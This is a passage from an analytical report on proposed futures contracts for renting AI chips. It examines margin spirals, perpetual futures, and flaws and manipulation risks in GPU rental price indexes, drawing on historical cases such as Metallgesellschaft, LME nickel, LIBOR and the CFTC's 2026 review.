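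Compute looks more like coil, because demand for it is hard to predict and an hour on one cluster may be worth much less than an hour on another. If CME's contracts start trading, researchers could compare rents for the H100 and B200 with rents for chips that have no futures. But customers can switch between chips, so any effect of futures on H100 and B200 rents would partly spread to rents for the other chips, and the comparison would understate the effect.

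## Margin calls and forced selling

A futures trader who can't meet a margin call, a demand to top up a deposit, loses the position even if the price is about to recover. If many traders run out of cash at once, the orders that close their positions push the price further in the same direction and drain other traders' cash. A moderate price change can then become a large one without any new information about chips.

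### How a margin spiral works

Exchanges usually set the opening deposit, or initial margin, high enough to cover the loss from a bad day or two. Cash then passes from losing traders to winning ones at least once a day, in payments called variation margin.

Suppose speculators each buy $10 million of compute futures with an initial margin of 10%, or $1 million, and the price then falls 10%. Each has lost $1 million and holds a position worth $9 million. The table shows how much each must sell if the exchange keeps margin at 10%, and if it raises margin to 20% because the price has become more volatile.

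| Own money at the start | Money left after the fall | Forced sales at 10% margin | Forced sales at 20% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.0m | 0 | $9.0m | $9.0m |
| $1.5m | $0.5m | $4.0m | $6.5m |
| $2.0m | $1.0m | 0 | $4.0m |
| $3.0m | $2.0m | 0 | 0 |

A fall of this size would not be unusual. *Tracking the AI trade in prediction markets and perpetuals* (Armani, 2026) reports that Ornn's index of B200 rents dropped 13% in the four weeks to 17 August.

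The forced sales lower the price again. If each 1% fall causes sales that lower the price another 0.6%, an initial 10% fall is followed by falls of 6%, 3.6% and so on, about 25% in all. If each 1% fall causes a further fall of 1% or more, the selling continues until somebody with cash buys or the speculators have nothing left to sell. Forced buying can likewise push the price up, because a short seller who runs out of cash has to buy.

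*Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2009) describes two spirals that feed each other. In the loss spiral, forced sales reduce the value of what speculators still hold. In the margin spiral, whoever sets the margin sees the price swing and can't tell whether news or a lack of buyers caused it. They ask for more collateral to be safe, speculators trade less, and the price swings more. In October 1987, the margin on an S&P 500 futures contract rose from $5,000 to $15,000.

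Margins can also calm a market. If lenders know that a price is low only because there are temporarily too few buyers, they can ask for less collateral, since the price will probably recover. But Brunnermeier and Pedersen expect margins to rise when fundamental value is hard to determine, and a GPU-hour two years from now is very hard to value.

Their model also explains why trading can dry up suddenly. Losses have little effect while speculators have plenty of money, but when they are close to their funding limit, a small further loss can stop them trading. Because speculators trade many assets, a fund that needs cash to meet margin calls on its compute futures may sell Nvidia shares to get it.

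In July 2026 this happened to Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that had bought AI shares with borrowed money. According to Armani, it had leverage of about four times, lost 67%, and sold most of its shares to the investment firm Citadel after margin calls. At that leverage, a fund that sells nothing on the way down loses that much when its shares fall by about 17%. Sosnick (2026) reports in *Awareness of a Leveraged Situation* that the market rallied substantially after news of the sale because it no longer had to absorb a forced seller. So fear of the fund's selling had probably pushed prices down, though the size of this effect can't be determined from the rally.

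### Hedgers can run out of cash too

Suppose a neocloud has sold 240,000 futures contracts to cover 24 months of rent on 10,000 chips. If the whole forward curve rises by $0.50 an hour, the neocloud must pay margin calls of 10,000 chips × 730 hours a month × 24 months × $0.50 = $87.6 million almost at once. The higher rents will bring in the same amount, but at $3.65 million a month over the 24 months.

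The neocloud could borrow to meet the margin call, but it would lose money. At 1% interest a month, the extra rent is worth about $77.5 million on the day of the call, roughly $10 million less than the neocloud has to pay. It could avoid that loss by selling 11% fewer contracts at the start, but it would still need $77.5 million in cash. Lenders may also refuse, since the chips and their rent probably secure the neocloud's building loans already. If it can't pay, its broker has to buy back 240,000 contracts in a rising market, which pushes the price up further. The neocloud is then left with a large loss and no protection if rents later fall.

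Nordic power companies, which also sell a product that can't be stored, faced large margin calls in 2022. They had sold electricity forward, and prices soared when Russia cut gas supplies to Europe. By late August the Finnish company Fortum had about €5 billion tied up in collateral, and the Finnish and Swedish governments offered the industry about $33 billion in loans and guarantees.

The most disputed case is Metallgesellschaft, a German industrial group that nearly went bankrupt in 1993. Its American oil subsidiary had promised customers monthly deliveries of fuel at fixed prices for five or ten years. To protect itself against rising prices, it bought one barrel of futures or similar private contracts for each barrel it still had to deliver. It couldn't buy enough contracts that ran for years, so it bought short-term ones and kept replacing them. The promised deliveries grew from 43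 million barrels in December 1992 to 154 million in September 1993.

Each $1 fall in the oil price requires $150 million in cash on a position of 150 million barrels, and oil fell by several dollars in the second half of 1993. Wahrenburg, in *Hedging Oil Price Risk*, puts the year's losses on these contracts at $1.25 billion, over $800 million of it in the last quarter. In December the subsidiary's partners refused to renew its private contracts, and NYMEX suspended the exemption that had let it hold such a large position. A group of banks rescued the parent company.

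Merton Miller, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Christopher Culp thought the hedge was basically sound. The Independent reported Miller's view that selling the contracts at the bottom was the wrong response to a temporary crisis and turned paper losses into real ones. Miller was a director of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, so he was not neutral. Critics such as Franklin Edwards and Michael Canter argued that the hedge was more than twice the right size, because the price of oil for distant delivery moves much less than next month's price. If next month's price falls by $1 and the distant price falls by 35 cents, the firm loses $1 on its futures and gains only 35 cents on its promise to the customer.

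Wahrenburg finds that much of the disagreement is about the time horizon. A firm that wants to limit its losses over a short period should hedge only about a third of its deliveries, but hedging every barrel worked very well over the full length of the customer contracts. In Miller and Culp's version, the final result depends on the gap between the spot price and next month's futures price, which they assume is constant, and not on the oil price itself. Wahrenburg calls this assumption unrealistic but adds that a gap that averages out over the years would be enough.

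In 1993 the gap between spot and futures prices turned against Metallgesellschaft. If next month's futures cost 25 cents a barrel more than spot, replacing contracts for 150 million barrels costs $37.5 million a month. Oil & Gas Journal's *Re-examining the Metallgesellschaft affair and its implication for oil traders* considers whether the firm was so large that its own trades changed the shape of the oil curve. Other traders knew roughly what it had to sell and buy each month, so they could offer it worse prices.

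Miller may have been right about the hedge, but a hedge that pays off over ten years doesn't help a company that runs out of money before then. A neocloud could avoid replacing its contracts every month by selling futures for all 36 months that CME lists. If only the nearest months trade actively, though, it would have to replace expiring contracts each month, as Metallgesellschaft did. With a falling curve, it would keep selling next month's contract below the current rent and lose money whenever rents didn't fall.

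### Nickel and British pensions in 2022

In March 2022, margin calls nearly broke the London Metal Exchange. Tsingshan, a Chinese company and the world's largest nickel producer, had a short position of roughly 150,000 tonnes, partly to hedge its own output. It held only about a fifth of this position directly on the exchange. The rest was in private contracts with banks, which had hedged by selling on the exchange, so the exchange could not see how much of the selling was due to one company.

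Russia's invasion of Ukraine made traders worry about supplies of Russian nickel. The price rose from about $25,000 a tonne in late February to $48,000 at the close on 7 March, which implies a paper loss of about $3.5 billion for Tsingshan. Tsingshan couldn't settle by delivering its own nickel, because most of it was not pure enough for the exchange. As short sellers and their brokers bought to limit their losses, the price passed $100,000 early the next morning.

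The exchange calculated that the next margin calls would total almost $20 billion and could bankrupt several of its members. It stopped trading, cancelled that morning's trades, worth about $12 billion, and kept the nickel market closed for over a week. Tsingshan's banks agreed not to demand more margin while the company reduced its position. By the end of March nickel cost a little over $30,000, so most of the rise to $100,000 had come from forced buying. The hedge fund Elliott and the trading firm Jane Street sued the exchange over the profits they lost when it cancelled the trades, but they lost the case. The British regulator later fined the exchange £9.2 million for its handling of the crisis.

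The pension crisis that September began with hedges that were working as intended. When long-term interest rates fall, providing for pensions due in 30 years costs more today. Many British funds had therefore borrowed to buy long-dated government bonds, or used derivatives with the same effect, to make money when rates fell. On 23 September the government announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them, and rates jumped. This made future pensions cheaper to provide, so most of the funds were better off overall. But the hedges lost money immediately, and the lenders asked the funds for collateral.

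Suppose a fund has £25 million of its own money and borrows £75 million to hold £100 million of bonds. If the bonds lose 20%, they are worth £80 million and the fund's own stake falls to £5 million. To bring its leverage back down from 16 times to 4, the fund must add £15 million in cash or sell £60 million of bonds. Many funds had to sell the same bonds in the same few days, and the price kept falling.

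On 28 September the Bank of England offered to buy up to £65 billion of long-dated bonds. The interest rate on 30-year bonds dropped by about a percentage point that day, and the Bank bought only £19.3 billion in total. Its staff later estimated that forced selling had caused at least half of the fall in bond prices. A central bank would have much less reason to buy GPU futures than to rescue the market for its own government's debt.

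### What a clearing house prevents

US futures exchanges must send their trades to a clearing house, as the CFTC notes in its request for comment. The clearing house becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer. If a trader defaults, the clearing house still pays the people on the other side of the trade. It uses the defaulting trader's collateral first, then usually some of its own money, and then a fund to which all its member firms have contributed.

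Central clearing prevents a chain of defaults in which nobody knows who can pay. It would also have made it harder for Archegos, an investment firm, to build up large bets on shares through private contracts with several banks, none of which knew the total. When Archegos failed in 2021, the banks lost about $10 billion, more than half of it at Credit Suisse. Semafor called the sale of Situational Awareness's shares a sequel to that collapse. Central clearing has limits, however, because a clearing house can monitor only the contracts it clears. A trader could hold compute positions at CME, Intercontinental Exchange and Architect, with more on a crypto exchange, and each might look modest on its own.

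Clearing also makes the need for cash more urgent rather than smaller, because a clearing house that waited for slow payers would be risking everyone else's money. The London Metal Exchange had a clearing house in 2022, which would have called for the $20 billion in margin.

A default in a small market can use up a large part of a clearing house's default fund. In September 2018 Einar Aas, a Norwegian who traded electricity futures with his own money, failed to meet a margin call after the gap between German and Nordic power prices moved far more than usual. His collateral fell €114 million short of covering the losses. Nasdaq's clearing house paid €7 million of that itself and took the other €107 million from the default fund, using about two thirds of what its members had put in.

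### Perpetual futures

A perpetual future never expires. Regular payments between buyers and sellers, called funding, keep its price near the index. When the contract trades above the index, buyers pay sellers, which makes buying less attractive and pulls the price down. When it trades below, sellers pay buyers.

The payments can be large. On many crypto exchanges, a contract that stays 0.1% above its index costs buyers about 0.1% every eight hours, or about 110% a year. Armani found that on 13 July 2026 buyers of a perpetual on shares in the Korean memory maker SK Hynix were paying 297% a year. With five times leverage, that rate uses up about 4% of a buyer's deposit every day. Two days later, sellers were paying 63% a year. A position can therefore switch between incurring a heavy charge and earning income within a couple of days.

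Crypto exchanges rarely make margin calls. When a trader's collateral falls below a minimum, software closes the position immediately, at any hour, so traders seldom owe more than they deposited. But they get no time to find cash, and the software keeps selling even when there are few buyers. If the sales don't cover the losses, the exchange uses an insurance fund. If that runs out, it closes some of the profitable positions on the other side, a practice known as auto-deleveraging.

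On 10 October 2025 President Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and Bitcoin fell from about $122,000 to $105,000. Crypto exchanges liquidated more than $19 billion of positions belonging to about 1.6 million accounts within a day, according to the data firm CoinGlass. Some smaller coins lost over half their value and regained much of it within hours, which suggests that forced selling caused much of the fall. Several exchanges also closed winning positions, so traders who had balanced one bet against another were left with only one of the two.

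The crash did little damage outside crypto. The $19 billion was the face value of the positions, so the traders' losses were much smaller, and they had already deposited most of the money they lost. The crash also didn't deter traders for long. According to Bloomingbit's *Hyperliquid Open Interest Rebounds to $14.3 Billion, Near Pre-'10/10 Crash' Level* (2026), open positions on Hyperliquid, a large crypto derivatives exchange, were $14.7 billion just before the crash and had nearly returned to that level eleven months later.

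### Perpetuals on GPU rents

Traders can already buy perpetual futures on chip rents. The crypto exchange Helix opened the first in August 2025, based on the hourly rent of an Nvidia H100 chip. Helix's *Introducing the First-Ever NVIDIA H100 Perpetual Futures Market* (2025) describes five times leverage and a price feed that updates every hour. At that leverage, a 20% move against a trader wipes out the whole deposit, and the exchange's software would normally close the position before then.

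Most of the leverage in AI is outside the market for computing power. In the week to 16 August 2026, Armani counted $7.16 billion of trading in Hyperliquid's perpetual futures on memory and storage companies, and $219 million in its Nvidia perpetual. On 27 July, as Korean shares fell, the exchange liquidated $86 million of SK Hynix positions, 9% of that day's trading in the contract. Contracts on computing rents attract little money, and neither Kalshi nor Polymarket has enough trading for a large company to hedge there.

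American exchanges may also list perpetuals on computing power. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Market That Never Sleeps* reports that in June 2026 CFTC staff cleared the way for two exchanges to turn older crypto contracts into true perpetuals, and that the agency has treated perpetuals of this kind as futures rather than swaps. Structured Retail Products reports that customers for Architect's planned GPU and memory perpetuals could post margin in dollars or in stablecoins, which are crypto tokens meant to be worth a dollar each. Stablecoin margin adds a risk because the tokens can fall below a dollar. In the October 2025 crash, the stablecoin USDe fell to about 65 cents on Binance, and traders who had used it as collateral lost positions solely because of that fall.

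The Hyperliquid Policy Center, an advocacy group for that kind of market, has asked the CFTC to allow compute perpetuals. According to EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (2026), its main argument is that a company with a continuing exposure could hold one position and never have to replace it. The group accepts limits on leverage and position sizes, and wants exchanges to show customers in dollars what funding may cost them. Another argument for allowing these contracts is that they could draw traders back from offshore venues, where American regulators have little authority.

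Perpetual futures are convenient for a company that rents chips from day to day, but their convenience is doubtful for a neocloud with two years of rent to protect, because a perpetual tracks only today's rent. To cover 24 months, the neocloud must sell perpetuals on 17,520 hours per chip and buy some back each month. Metallgesellschaft's hedge was similar, except that it involved the cost of replacing expiring futures each month instead of funding payments.

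Suppose the spot rent jumps by 50 cents for one month and the rest of the forward curve doesn't change. With dated futures on 10,000 chips, the neocloud must post $3.65 million, because only one month's price moved. With perpetuals, it must post the full $87.6 million, and it gets most of that back a month later if it survives. In a glut, the neocloud's short position would be profitable, but the exchange might close it if its insurance fund ran out, just when the neocloud needed the hedge.

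Perpetuals also have no forward curve, so they would not give builders and lenders a price for later years. They mainly suit people who want a leveraged bet on today's rent. The CFTC has asked whether perpetuals would pose special risks, and separately what safeguards could stop thin trading from causing "runaway price movements" in compute derivatives. On this evidence, the CFTC would do better to let dated futures build up some trading first.

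### How large positions would have to be

A young compute market could not do much damage by itself. If traders held 100,000 730-hour contracts at $2.50 an hour, the contracts would be worth $182.5 million, and a 20% overnight jump in price would move $36.5 million from sellers to buyers. A 20% move would produce a margin call as large as the one that alarmed the London Metal Exchange only if traders held about $100 billion of open contracts, or 55 million of them.

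Markets Media (2026) reports a guess by Brett Harrison of Architect that compute futures could reach $10 trillion of trading a year by 2030. Yearly trading is about 2.5 times production in electricity and 15 to 18 times in crude oil, and Harrison expects compute to fall in between. If the average position lasted two weeks, about $385 billion would be open at any time, and a 20% price move would require traders on the losing side to pay $77 billion in cash. But Harrison has an exchange to promote, and the estimate starts from spending on data centres, which is much larger than the rents that CME's index covers.

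Even in a market too small for anybody to call systemic, losses can reach outsiders if they fall on a weak company. The neocloud in the example above had sold $438 million of rent at $2.50. A margin call of $87.6 million could bankrupt it and leave its lenders with 10,000 used chips.

Losses in other markets could also make compute futures harder to trade. Jane Street, which Semafor expects to be a market-maker in compute futures, had invested in Situational Awareness and, according to Armani, told employees that it had lost $15 billion in July. Fortune (2026) reports that the losses shook the firm as it was preparing to sell $14.6 billion of bonds. If such a firm has to save cash after a fall in AI shares, it will probably quote fewer prices in smaller markets, and a neocloud that needs to trade then may find hardly anyone to trade with.

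## Settling futures on a small and mostly private rental market

A cash-settled compute future pays out on a published index, whether or not anyone paid that price to rent a chip. If the index is wrong, the payments are wrong, even when every trader is honest and can meet margin calls. Index companies have difficulty producing an accurate index because most of the money in the rental market is spent under private contracts.

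### How to build a rental index

CF Benchmarks' *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026) sets out a full method, but it is a draft that the company's oversight body has not approved. Every hour, software collects advertised on-demand prices for one version of the H100 from 15 approved providers, none of them hyperscalers. It converts each price to a rate for one chip and removes duplicates. The index is the average of the remaining offers, which count equally except that no company's offers can carry more than 25% of the weight. If one company posts 60 of 100 offers at $3.00 and everyone else charges $2.50, the simple average is $2.80, and the cap lowers it to about $2.63.

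To remove suspicious prices, the software drops a company if its average price has changed by more than 33% since its last accepted figure, or is more than 60% away from the median company's. The company returns once its price is within 30% of the median. If fewer than five companies remain, the index keeps its previous value.

These checks catch typing errors, but they could also keep the index too high at the start of a glut. Suppose every company charges $2.50 and one neocloud, short of customers, cuts its price to $1.50. The software drops the new price for changing too fast, then keeps it out for being 40% below the median. The index omits the lowest price on the market until other companies cut theirs too.

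CF Benchmarks avoids most adjustments by using only one kind of chip and one kind of rental. Another approach is to publish many narrow prices. Shanghai Metals Market's *Launch of SMM GPU Cloud Compute Spot Price Index* (2026) describes separate Chinese price series for each chip model, memory size, region and billing term. These series combine completed deals with public listings.

Shanghai Metals Market also offers a single price index for the whole market. The index converts five chip models, including Huawei's Ascend 910B, into H100 equivalents and assumes a complete eight-chip server with standard terms for power and bandwidth, according to the firm's *Launch of the SMM Computing Power Rental Composite Price Index* (2026).

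The conversion rate is partly a matter of judgement. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* compares conversions based on chip makers' data sheets with conversions calibrated on real use. The two differ by 31% for the Ascend 910B and 74% for AMD's MI300X. The paper's authors work for a company that promotes its own unit of computing power. CME and Silicon Data also announced a conversion unit in May 2026, but their final contracts track the H100 and B200 separately.

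An index also needs to adjust for networking, because chips with fast links between them are worth more for training large models. If such chips usually rent for 30 cents more, an index company can subtract 30 cents from their price before averaging. But if a rush to train new models doubles that premium and the company still subtracts 30 cents, the index rises even though the rent on ordinary chips hasn't changed.

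### Silicon Data, Ornn and Compute Desk

Three companies supply the indexes for the main American plans. Silicon Data, CME's partner, launched its H100 index in May 2025. Silicon Data (2025) said it used 3.5 million prices from rental platforms and adjusted for differences in how companies set up H100s.

Ornn, Intercontinental Exchange's partner, bases its index on completed deals. Chowdhry (2026), in *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts*, writes that the futures will follow "live-traded spot prices" for the main types of chip. The index was only six months old in April 2026, according to BriefGlance's *Ornn AI Brings GPU Pricing to Bloomberg, Taming the Compute Market* (2026).

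Compute Desk's index comes closest to measuring the private market. Architect and a rival exchange, Nodal, plan futures that will settle against it. Transformer reports that Compute Desk collects private rental deals from cloud providers, adjusts them for configuration and location, and converts them to a common type of rental. It also uses asking prices. Architect's Brett Harrison calls the result a "smooth, averaged index". Smoothing reduces the effect of one odd deal but delays the index's response to a real change in rents.

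Advertised prices are easy to check, but they may not be what anyone pays. Completed deals are better evidence of what it costs to rent chips, but there are fewer of them and outsiders can't easily verify them. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares an index of neocloud transactions with a sample of 36 advertised rates, whose median was $3.53. Settling on the advertised median instead of the transaction index, a gap of 79 cents an hour, would change the payout on one CME-sized contract by $577.

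Rival indexes can also differ on the direction and size of a price change. *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, an unofficial guide that favours Silicon Data, describes a chart from late May 2026 on which Silicon Data's H100 index rose steadily and modestly while a competing index labelled as Ornn's moved very differently. A neocloud's hedge might therefore work well on one exchange and badly on another.

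All three index companies have commercial ties to the market they measure. WatersTechnology's *New GPU indexes to provide transparency into AI compute* lists the trading firms DRW and Jump Trading as backers of Silicon Data, and Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* page announces investments by Bank of America and Citi. According to theCUBE, Ornn also runs an exchange for compute. Srinivasan (2026), in *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures*, reports that Compute Desk will spend some of its new funding on trading tools. An investor who trades the futures would profit from seeing the index early or influencing how the company calculates it, though these ties are not evidence of wrongdoing.

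### Two H100s can do different amounts of work

Transformer reports that Silicon Data found the performance of rented Nvidia chips can vary by as much as 38% in real-world conditions. If a slow chip and one that does 38% more work both rented for $2.50 an hour, a customer who knew the difference would pay up to $3.45 for the faster one. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports on more than a thousand runs of Silicon Data's benchmark and attributes the differences mainly to the systems around the chips.

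The typical difference is probably much smaller. NVIDIA says its partners' clusters often train models 8% to 12% more slowly than its reference design, using identical systems. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025) cites a study of five clusters by Sinha and colleagues, in which performance variation between identical chips averaged 8% and reached 22% in the most variable case, with outliers up to 1.5 times slower than the median chip.

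A steady difference in quality does little harm to a hedge. If a neocloud's slow chips always earn 20 cents an hour less than the index, selling futures at $2.50 locks in $2.30. The hedge is less reliable if the discount changes. It might shrink to 10 cents in a shortage, when customers take any chip they can get, and grow to 60 cents in a glut, when they can be choosy. In the glut, the neocloud would end up with $1.90 an hour, 40 cents less than it expected, even though a glut is what it wanted protection from.

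### The missing private contracts

An index of neocloud rents leaves out the largest AI companies' private deals and the data centres they build for themselves. Even if it measured the small public market accurately, it could be a poor guide to the market that matters most to lenders. The CFTC has asked whether futures should settle on data that it may be unable to verify.

The resulting basis risk depends on how closely the index and a hedger's own rent move together. If their changes have correlation r, the best possible hedge leaves √(1 − r²) of the volatility in the hedger's rent. At a correlation of 0.9 it leaves 44%, and at 0.5 it leaves 87%. Even 0.9 may be optimistic for a company that negotiates one big contract a year.

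Rental prices can move far apart, as they did in early 2026. According to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, the middle half of one-year H100 contracts cost $1.50 to $2.05 an hour in January and $2.00 to $2.70 in March, a rise of about 32% at the midpoint. The firm's composite index, which gives hyperscalers extra weight, stayed between $2.80 and $2.83. A developer hedging a one-year renewal with a future on that composite would have gained almost nothing from it to offset the higher contract price. No exchange plans to use this composite, but a neocloud index could diverge from contract prices in the same way.

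SemiAnalysis also lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April. When chips are sold out, an index of advertised on-demand prices measures what a chip would cost to rent if one were available. If neoclouds don't change their advertised prices because they have nothing to rent out, the index will understate the shortage.

Harrison responds that no index is perfect and that hedging part of the risk is still useful. That is fair, provided everyone treats the futures as a partial hedge. A lender who assumes that futures have fixed a neocloud's income will lend more than the neocloud can repay when rents fall.

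### Why cash settlement invites distortion

In 1992 Praveen Kumar and Duane Seppi showed that traders can manipulate a cash-settled futures market, even though they can't corner it by buying up the goods and demanding delivery. In their model, someone with no special information buys futures, then buys in the spot market just before settlement to raise the price that decides the payout. The futures profit exceeds the loss on the spot purchases. Others sell the futures because they can't tell the manipulator's order from anyone else's. The profit shrinks as more people try the same trick.

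For a contract covering 730 hours, a 10-cent rise in the month's index pays the buyer $73. A trader who had bought 20,000 contracts would gain $1.46 million. Suppose the trader causes that rise by renting 500 chips for the whole month at 50 cents an hour above the market price. The extra cost is 500 × 730 × $0.50 = $182,500, or an eighth of the gain.

The calculation assumes that those 500 chips make up a fifth of the rentals in the index. If the index covered more rentals, the same overpayment would move it less.

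| Chips in the index sample | Rise in the index | Gain on 20,000 contracts | Cost of overpaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 10 cents | $1,460,000 | $182,500 |
| 10,000 | 2.5 cents | $365,000 | $182,500 |
| 20,000 | 1.25 cents | $182,500 | $182,500 |
| 50,000 | 0.5 cents | $73,000 | $182,500 |

The trader breaks even when the sample contains as many chips as the trader has contracts, whatever the size of the overpayment, because doubling the overpayment doubles both the gain and the cost. So if the futures market grows much faster than the public rental market, distorting the index becomes more tempting. Heavier futures trading makes it easier to build a position larger than the index sample, even though it usually makes a futures price harder to manipulate.

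A neocloud has cheaper methods. The CFTC asks about three: changing an advertised rate, moving chips onto or off a platform that the index covers, and making or refusing deals while the index company is collecting data. Under CF Benchmarks' draft rules, a neocloud with 25% of the weight could raise its advertised price from $2.50 to $3.25 and, an hour later, to $4.00, because neither increase exceeds 33% and $4.00 is no more than 60% above the median. The index would rise by 37.5 cents. The neocloud may lose new customers, but only a few if nearly all of its chips are on long contracts.

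Prices from real deals can also be misleading. David Wender of Symmetric Research, which is developing a standard unit of compute for lenders, told Transformer that a provider could report a high GPU price while secretly discounting storage in the same package. For instance, a customer might pay $2.80 for a chip and get 30 cents' worth of storage free. A trader who overpaid a friendly neocloud could likewise recover most of the $182,500 cost through another contract.

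### Averaging, verification and surveillance

If the payout depends on the average index over a month, a manipulator has to distort the index every day. If it depends on one day, moving the index by the same 10 cents costs $6,000 instead of $182,500. Basing the index on the median rental price instead of the average also helps, because overpaying by $5 has no more effect on the median than overpaying by 50 cents. But a provider with many listings can still shift the median.

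Index companies can verify a deal by checking the contract and the payment, which would catch invented rentals and advertised prices that nobody pays. They would need the customer's whole bill to catch Wender's hidden discount, and they might need other contracts between the same two companies to catch a rebate.

Surveillance can also include comparing rentals with futures positions. A company that starts paying above-market rental prices just after buying 20,000 contracts should attract attention. The exchange has the data on positions, while the index company and the platforms have the data on rentals, so someone has to combine them. The CFTC has asked whether exchanges should arrange to share information with every platform and provider behind an index.

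Kristin Johnson, a former CFTC commissioner, told Transformer that the agency has no authority to supervise the technology companies behind these prices. US law lets the CFTC punish anyone who knowingly files false reports that affect a commodity's price. But punishment usually comes years later, and by then lenders may have acted on the false price.

### How a false index could feed a boom

Traders who distort settlements would mostly add noise, because some want a higher index and others a lower one. An upward bias that lasts for years would do more to encourage overbuilding. Indebted neoclouds have a reason to create one when rents weaken, much as office landlords offer free months instead of cutting the official rent because their lenders look at it.

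Suppose the true rent falls from $2.40 to $2.00 over a year, but neoclouds keep reporting $2.40 and give customers free storage to make up the difference. On the terms of the earlier loan example, lenders would still offer about $32,970 per chip, although the true rent would support only $25,640. Builders would keep ordering chips even though customers no longer wanted as many at the old price.

The correction could be abrupt. Once one large neocloud openly cuts its price, the others have to follow or lose customers, and a decline that took a year appears in the index within days. Holders of futures must then post $292 per contract in margin, and every lender learns at the same time that its collateral is worth less.

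Manipulating the index is different from ordinary speculation. A trader who is too optimistic about AI can push up the futures price, but loses money when the contract settles at a lower rent. Friedman's argument relies on such losses. A trader who can raise the index itself makes money on the same purchase, and honest traders who correctly bet on lower rents lose. Adding more honest speculators won't help much if they can't get the index corrected before settlement.

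Hedging gives some neoclouds the opposite incentive. A neocloud that has sold futures on more chips than it rents out at market prices gains from a lower index, so it has no reason to exaggerate rents. A mixture of hedged and unhedged contributors would make a lasting bias in the index less likely, but the CFTC could rely on this only if it knew each contributor's positions.

### Electricity in California and LIBOR

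In California, suppliers manipulated the physical market as well as the published prices. During the crisis of 2000–2001, the state's utilities had to buy most of their electricity at spot prices and resell it to most customers at a frozen rate. Severin Borenstein, James Bushnell and Frank Wolak calculated that wholesale spending rose from about $2 billion in the summer of 1999 to $9 billion in the summer of 2000, and attributed 59% of the increase to suppliers' power over prices. Enron's traders also exploited the market's rules. Blackouts followed, and the state's largest utility went bankrupt.

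Trade publications calculated price indexes for natural gas, which fuels many of California's power plants, from prices that traders reported to them. Traders at several energy companies reported invented deals to help their own positions, and the CFTC eventually collected about $300 million in penalties. This is a close precedent for an index that relies on companies to report their private rentals.

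The electricity crisis is a looser comparison. A grid operator must buy enough power every second or cut people off, whereas an AI company can postpone a training run when rents jump. Transformer adds that Enron dealt in private contracts, while compute futures will trade on regulated exchanges with central clearing. Clearing makes sure losing traders pay what they owe, but it doesn't make the index correct. If anything, California had too few forward contracts. If generators had already sold most of their power at fixed prices, they would have gained much less by driving up the spot price.

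LIBOR, the London interbank offered rate, is the best-known case of a distorted index. Each working day, a panel of banks estimated what it would cost them to borrow from one another. The administrator discarded the highest and lowest quarters of the estimates and averaged the rest. From at least 2005, traders at several banks asked colleagues to raise or lower their estimates to benefit derivatives positions. During the financial crisis, Barclays also gave low estimates to avoid looking weak. It paid about $450 million in penalties in 2012, and other banks paid billions more.

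Discarding extreme estimates made LIBOR harder to move, but small changes were worth a lot of money. If one bank's estimate raised the average by half of a hundredth of a percentage point, a trader receiving that rate on $10 billion for three months would gain $125,000. The banks' estimates were also opinions, since many of the banks hardly borrowed from each other during the crisis, whereas compute indexes start from real offers or deals. There is little sign that the daily favours between traders caused the credit boom, but the low estimates helped to hide the banks' problems once the bust began. Neoclouds that concealed falling rents would help to hide their own problems in much the same way.

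Supporters of compute futures can reply that traders with money at stake will check the index. In the example of the 20,000 contracts, the sellers lose $1.46 million and would be willing to pay an analyst to find out why. They can compare Silicon Data's figure with Ornn's, or try to rent a chip at the published price. Such checks should expose a large error in advertised prices fairly quickly, though secret discounts in private contracts would be hard to detect this way.

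LIBOR shows that a benchmark can go uncorrected for years after people find a problem with it. In spring 2008 the Wall Street Journal reported that several banks' estimates looked too low compared with the cost of insuring their debt. Investors could see the same evidence, and trillions of dollars of derivatives depended on the rate. Regulators still took four years to announce the first penalty. In the meantime, a trader who knew the rate was wrong could not profit by betting on the correct one, because every contract still paid out on the published figure.

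## Contract designs and rules that could limit the damage

CME has not yet opened trading in compute futures, mainly because of doubts about the settlement index. The CFTC has extended its review twice, and a launch before 2027 now looks unlikely. Kutler reports that the agency's chair, Michael Selig, told one audience that the market "will power the intelligence economy". Approval with conditions therefore seems more likely than refusal, and exchanges have already tried most of the possible conditions in other markets.

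### The American review

Selig cast the only vote on the CFTC's request for comment in August 2026. The request proposes no rules. Among other things, the agency asks whether futures would change how neoclouds set advertised rates, price private contracts and divide capacity among customers. None of the numbered questions is about lending or data-centre construction, where a misleading forward curve could do the most damage.

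The CFTC's comment period closed on 20 October, and the agency had more than 100 responses by the end of that month, according to Srinivasan's *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (2026). The law firm Sidley sees the CFTC's questions as a sign that the agency is ready to follow them with regulation (*CFTC Seeks Comment on Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts*, 2026).

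CME had hoped to start trading the contracts on 5 October. 金融界's *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026), on a Chinese financial news site, reports that on 21 September the CFTC told CME the contracts raised "novel or complex" issues and took another 45 days, until 9 November. 金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫！* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report and documents that The Information obtained, reports that on 4 November CME agreed to a further 60 days, until about 8 January 2027. The Financial Times put the extension at 60 days or more and said that the CFTC planned more meetings with the index companies.

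CME agreed on the condition that no other regulated exchange may list a similar contract during the extra 60 days. *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that CME's chief executive, Terrence Duffy, had already asked in August why CME faced a long review when Kalshi offered a similar product. CME has a commercial reason to care whether a rival lists first, because traders prefer the exchange where others already trade, and the first exchange to attract them is hard to displace.

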